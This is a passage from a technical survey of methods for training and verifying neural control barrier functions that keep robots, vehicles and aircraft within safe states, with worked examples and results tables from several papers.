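where f is the system's velocity and θ is the angle between f and the gradient of h. Suppose ‖∇h‖ = 1 and ‖f‖ = 100. A seemingly large value of ḣ = 1 then means that θ is 89.4 degrees, so the system moves almost parallel to the boundary. If the verifier's approximation allows the gradient to turn by 0.6 degrees, it can no longer rule out that h is falling. The network can also meet a larger ε₃ by multiplying h by a constant, which changes neither the boundary nor the angle.

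Zhao and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the angle itself:

max(0, ε₅ − ḣ/(‖∇h‖ ‖f‖)).

The bicycle-balancing task used ε₅ = 0.35, which keeps θ below about 70 degrees at the samples near the boundary and leaves room for a direction error of about 20 degrees.

The method produced verified certificates for all five test systems, but the certificate network had only ten neurons and the controller network only five. Verification took at most 15 seconds for the three systems with two state variables. For the two systems with three variables, it took 22 and 101 minutes.

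The verified car controller was safe but performed poorly because the car settled far from the line. Raising ε₂ to 0.8 brought it closer, but it still settled more than 0.5 from the line, and reducing the distance further required additional loss terms for stability. A larger ε₂ also tends to shrink the certified set, because there must be enough space for h to fall from zero to −ε₂ before the unsafe states begin.

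### Training on the verifier's counterexamples

A margin applies everywhere, even where the certificate already works. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a verifier during training to find where the network needs more data.

Their loss has a specific target function. Let c(x) be the distance to the edge of the permitted region, with a negative sign outside it. At permitted states, the loss is the absolute value of

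min{c(x) − h(x), max ḣ + γh(x) − λ},

where the inner maximum is over the available inputs. At forbidden states, it is max(0, h(x) + λ). With λ = 0, the target is a value function that has the largest possible safe set, so the network cannot satisfy the loss by marking every state as unsafe. A positive λ adds slack to the conditions but makes the safe set smaller. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.05.

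The training loop has four steps:

1. Train the network for 20 passes through the data.
2. Divide the state space into boxes and compute bounds on h and on the control condition in each box.
3. Split every box that fails, until it either passes or reaches a minimum size.
4. Add the centers of the smallest failing boxes to the training data and start again.

If every box passes, the network is a valid control barrier function. A box can fail just because its bounds are too loose, so the added points may not be real counterexamples. Training on them still helps because it increases the slack where the proof is hardest.

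The main test used a 36-neuron network on an inverted pendulum with limited torque and two state variables. After training on a fixed set of 100,000 points, the network still violated the control condition at some points of a denser test set. With the verifier used during training, it passed after 240 epochs. The table compares this method with two kinds of unverified function and with a logic-based solver that supplies only a few counterexamples per round.

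| Method | Total time | Test points that violate the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Grid solver, spacing 0.2 | 5 s | 1.9% |
| Grid solver, spacing 0.05 | 104 s | 0.0064% |
| Neural function without a verifier | 585 s | 0.0013% |
| Same loss, logic-based solver | 5,312 s | 0.77% |
| Same loss, box verifier | 1,214 s | 0% |

The neural function without a verifier failed at only 13 of the million test points, so a smaller test would probably have missed those violations. The logic-based solver reached the limit of 100 rounds without a proof. It took 1.34 seconds per counterexample, compared with 0.004 seconds for the box verifier.

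The verified safe set was larger than the one from the neural function without a verifier, which depended on an initial guess of the safe set. The verified set was smaller than the fine-grid solver's, partly because of the margin λ.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used a learned function as a safety filter while a simulated robot learned to navigate around an obstacle. Several training runs without the filter ended in a collision, but none with it did. With the filter, the robot earned more reward at the very start, but its reward then grew more slowly and leveled off lower. The researchers attribute the slower growth and lower final reward to a safe set that is smaller than necessary, which restricted exploration.

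Training is not guaranteed to produce a valid barrier function, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Training on counterexamples can still help a lot, as it did in SEEV's runs.

### Sets in place of points

A loss can also cover whole regions directly. Instead of checking samples, Kranzlmüller and colleagues bound the network's output over sets of states. Their loss is the sum of

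- max(0, ε + the upper bound on h over the unsafe states)
- max(0, −the lower bound on h over the starting states)
- max(0, ε − the lower bound on ḣ), added up over small sets that together cover the boundary.

The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to find it again at each training step. It splits the state space, discards the pieces where h cannot be zero, and repeats this with the rest. A loss of zero therefore proves that the certificate is valid, but a positive loss can mean either that the certificate is invalid or that the bounds are too loose.

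Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the set-based method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random starts for each. Every run produced a valid certificate, and average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded in 70% to 100% of runs. The set-based method was faster than FOSSIL on nine systems. On the eight-variable system, it took 1.0 second on average, compared with 47.7 for FOSSIL. On a two-variable system with exponential dynamics, however, it took 19 seconds and FOSSIL took 0.1.

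These results are weak evidence that the method works for large networks. For all six systems with more than three variables, h was a single linear layer, so its boundary was flat. The researchers also chose the network and the fineness of the splitting separately for each system. When they varied these choices on a linear system with four variables, the single layer always succeeded, but networks with nonlinear layers succeeded in only 30% to 90% of runs. On the system with exponential dynamics, the single layer always failed. Deeper networks also failed with coarse splitting but succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs with finer splitting.

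The loss does not reward a large certified set, which only has to include the starting states. This is enough to prove one system safe, but a safety filter built on such a set could be unnecessarily restrictive.

Bounds over sets of states are also useful when full safety can't be guaranteed. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023) point out that existing guarantees for learned controllers require very dense data near the boundary of the safe set, which is hard to collect. They first train a robot's controller to imitate safe trajectories. They then divide the robot's safe positions and orientations into cells and, for each cell, compute a region that contains every state the robot can reach from it in one step. They train the controller further with a penalty for overlap between these regions and the unsafe states, subdividing only the cells from which the robot might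 leave the safe set. If some overlap remains, its size limits how far the robot can enter the unsafe states, even from states without data.

### The value of a known controller

To rule out an empty certified set, many designers list states that h must mark as safe. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) explains why this list is hard to choose. If the list includes states that no controller can keep safe, no valid h exists, and training typically places the boundary too far out. If the list is too short, the certified set may be much smaller than necessary.

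A good barrier function is especially hard to choose when inputs are limited. For example, an object with position p and velocity v might have to stay at p ≥ 0 when its acceleration cannot exceed 1 in magnitude. A standard barrier function imposes the condition v + kp ≥ 0 for a constant k. With k = 1, an object at p = 10 may approach the boundary at a speed of 10. It needs a distance of at least 50 to stop from that speed, so it crosses the boundary. According to So and colleagues, this barrier function is valid only for k = 0, which forbids all motion toward the boundary.

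Their method starts from a controller π that respects the input limits. This controller plays the role of a backup maneuver, and a network learns the resulting barrier function,

V(x) = the lowest value of c along the path that starts at x and follows π.

This function meets both conditions for a control barrier function. V is never higher than c, so it is negative at every forbidden state. Following π never lowers V, because the lowest future value cannot fall as the system moves along its path. Therefore, wherever V is differentiable, the input π chooses satisfies the control condition for any α.

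The training program runs π for a time T from many starting states. For each run, it records the lowest value m of c and the final state x_T. It then trains the network to satisfy

V̂(x₀) = min{m, V̂(x_T)}

by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides. For example, suppose the car with the exact barrier function d − v²/10 starts 50 meters from a wall at 20 m/s. After two seconds of full braking at 5 m/s², it is 20 meters away and moving at 10 m/s. The exact value there is 10, so the target is min{20, 10} = 10, which is also the exact value at the start.

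As with DeepReach's equation, a low enough constant is a valid but useless solution. To avoid this, So and colleagues discount the future and gradually reduce the discount to zero during training. While the discount is positive, the solution may violate the control condition, the same problem that produces falsely safe states in discounted reachability functions.

A filter based on the exact V can accept proposed actions from any other controller and still keep the system safe when it starts in any state from which π could keep it safe. The set of such states may be small if π is poor, so the method treats the filtered controller as a new π and repeats the training. On a simple system with position and velocity, two rounds were enough to cover almost all of the true safe set. The paper does not prove that the process always converges.

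They tested the method in simulation on systems with up to 16 state variables. One simulation used an F-16 aircraft with a test controller that commanded a dive into the ground. In the two-dimensional slice they plotted, the method kept the aircraft safe from a much larger region of starting states than the other methods did. In another test, two drones had to avoid a moving obstacle while staying within communication range. After two rounds, the share of unsafe starting states was close to zero, 90% lower than with the next best method. The researchers also flew two real drones around a walking robot, and the filter prevented collisions by correcting an unsafe controller.

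This approach gives the network a valid target, but the trained network only approximates it. The squared loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so V̂ can still mark unsafe states as safe. So and colleagues stress that they cannot claim a safety guarantee without verifying the control condition. The method also needs an accurate model of the system, although they report that model errors caused no major problems in the drone tests.

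### Caution on unfamiliar states

Some designers have only recorded data and cannot safely collect more. A filter trained on such data changes the system's actions, which can lead the system to states that the data do not cover. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) adds a term that lowers h at such states.

The loss uses the usual penalties to make h positive at recorded safe states and negative at recorded unsafe ones. It also penalizes recorded actions that led to safe states if they violate the control condition, and those that led to unsafe states if they satisfy it. A further term penalizes large changes in h between consecutive states.

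The new conservative term takes each recorded safe state, samples random actions there, and uses a learned model to predict the next state x′ᵥ for each action v. It then adds

τ ln Σ exp(h(x′ᵥ)/τ)

to the loss, with a weight that the designer chooses. For small τ, this expression is close to the largest of the predicted values h(x′ᵥ), so training mainly lowers the most optimistic ones. At recorded states, the other terms keep h from falling too far.

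The table compares the conservative filter with one trained without the new term. In the navigation task, a robot uses camera images to reach a goal, and the figures are averages for two controllers that imitate recorded behavior. In the Swimmer and Hopper tasks, simulated robots must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. The figures for these two tasks are averages for five controllers, and a cost below 1 counts as safe.

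| Task | Measure | No filter | Ordinary filter | Conservative filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera navigation | Runs with a collision | 29% | 11% | 0% |
| Camera navigation | Runs that reached the goal | 95% | 73% | 90% |
| Swimmer | Cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 |
| Swimmer | Reward | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Hopper | Cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Hopper | Reward | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

On Swimmer, the ordinary filter made the robot less safe than no filter. Tabbara and Sibai suggest the filter may have moved the robot further from the recorded data. In a simpler navigation task, where the robot had access to its exact position, both filters prevented every collision, so the conservative term brought no benefit.

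Some failures don't show up in the averages. With a third controller in the camera task, the conservative filter still allowed collisions in 4% of runs. With one of the five controllers, the filter's average cost was above 1 on both Swimmer and Hopper. Each combination in the camera task had only 50 runs, so zero collisions would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 6%.

The conservative term can also exclude states that are safe but missing from the data. Designers must tune its weight and τ to exclude unfamiliar states reliably, and Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee that the filter avoids unsafe or unfamiliar states.

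### Repair after the constraints change

Even a verified certificate becomes invalid if a new obstacle appears inside its certified set, and retraining everything can take too long for the operator. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the old certificate and controller wherever possible and replace them only in a box around the obstacle.

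The systems move in discrete steps. The original certificate h satisfies h(next state) ≥ λh(x) for some λ between 0 and 1, so h stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. Inside the box, a new function h_new satisfies a similar condition with its own factor λ′. The combined certificate equals h outside the box and αh_new inside it, where α is a positive constant that puts the two functions on a common scale.

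The two functions need not agree at the edge of the box, but the combined certificate must not become negative when the system crosses that edge. Lv and colleagues require two inequalities:

- On entry: α × (lowest h_new just after entry) ≥ λ × (highest h just before entry)
- On exit: lowest h just after exit ≥ αλ′ × (highest h_new just before exit)

If both conditions hold, the combined value after every step is at least λ or λ′ times the previous one, so it never becomes negative. Since it is negative at every unsafe state, old or new, the system never reaches one.

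Suppose λ = λ′ = 0.9. If h is at most 0.5 before entry and h_new is at least 0.3 afterward, α must be at least 1.5. If h_new is at most 0.4 before exit and h is at least 0.6 afterward, α must be at most 1.67, so 1.6 works. But if h_new can reach 0.5 before exit, α must be at most 1.33, and no value works. The system might still be safe, because the inequalities combine worst cases from different crossings.

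The repair program tries three methods in order of increasing cost:

1. It keeps the controller and all layers of an existing certificate except the last, and looks for new last-layer weights. The certificate conditions are linear in these weights, so the program can solve for them on a grid of states. Lipschitz margins extend the result to the states between grid points.
2. If no suitable weights exist, it also adjusts the controller inside the box to reduce the remaining violations.
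3. If this fails or takes too long, it retrains both the controller and the certificate, but only inside the box.

After a successful repair, reachability analysis finds the states where the system can cross the edge of the box, and the program checks the entry and exit inequalities.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one at a time, to each of four benchmarks. Their method repaired the certificate every time. Retraining from scratch succeeded on three of the benchmarks after the first obstacle, but in every other case it did not succeed within the two-hour limit.

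| Benchmark | First obstacle, full retraining | First obstacle, repair | Third obstacle, repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | 86 s |

The paper reports that repair was on average 17.3 times as fast as retraining where retraining succeeded. This average covers only three cases, with speedups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. Later repairs were usually faster because they could reuse the certificate from the previous repair. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than with the original controller.

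The size of the box affects whether a repair succeeds. On the mountain car and the pendulum, a box with a margin of 60% of the default was too small for the first two methods. With margins of 80% and 100%, changing the last layer was enough and took 8 to 15 seconds. A margin of 140% required local retraining, which took 403 seconds on the mountain car and 863 on the pendulum.

The alternative to repair is a shield, which checks actions while the system runs and replaces unsafe ones. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, a shield added 573 seconds of computation, and the repairs took 96 seconds. The shielded system succeeded in 97% of runs and the repaired one in all of them. At these rates, repair takes less total computation time after about 33 runs on B1 and about 146 on B2, so a shield needs less computation for an obstacle that soon disappears.

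A system also needs protection during the repair, because it has no valid certificate for the new obstacle until the repair is finished. For the first obstacle on the pendulum, the repair took more than 15 minutes, during which an operator would have to stop the system or use a shield.
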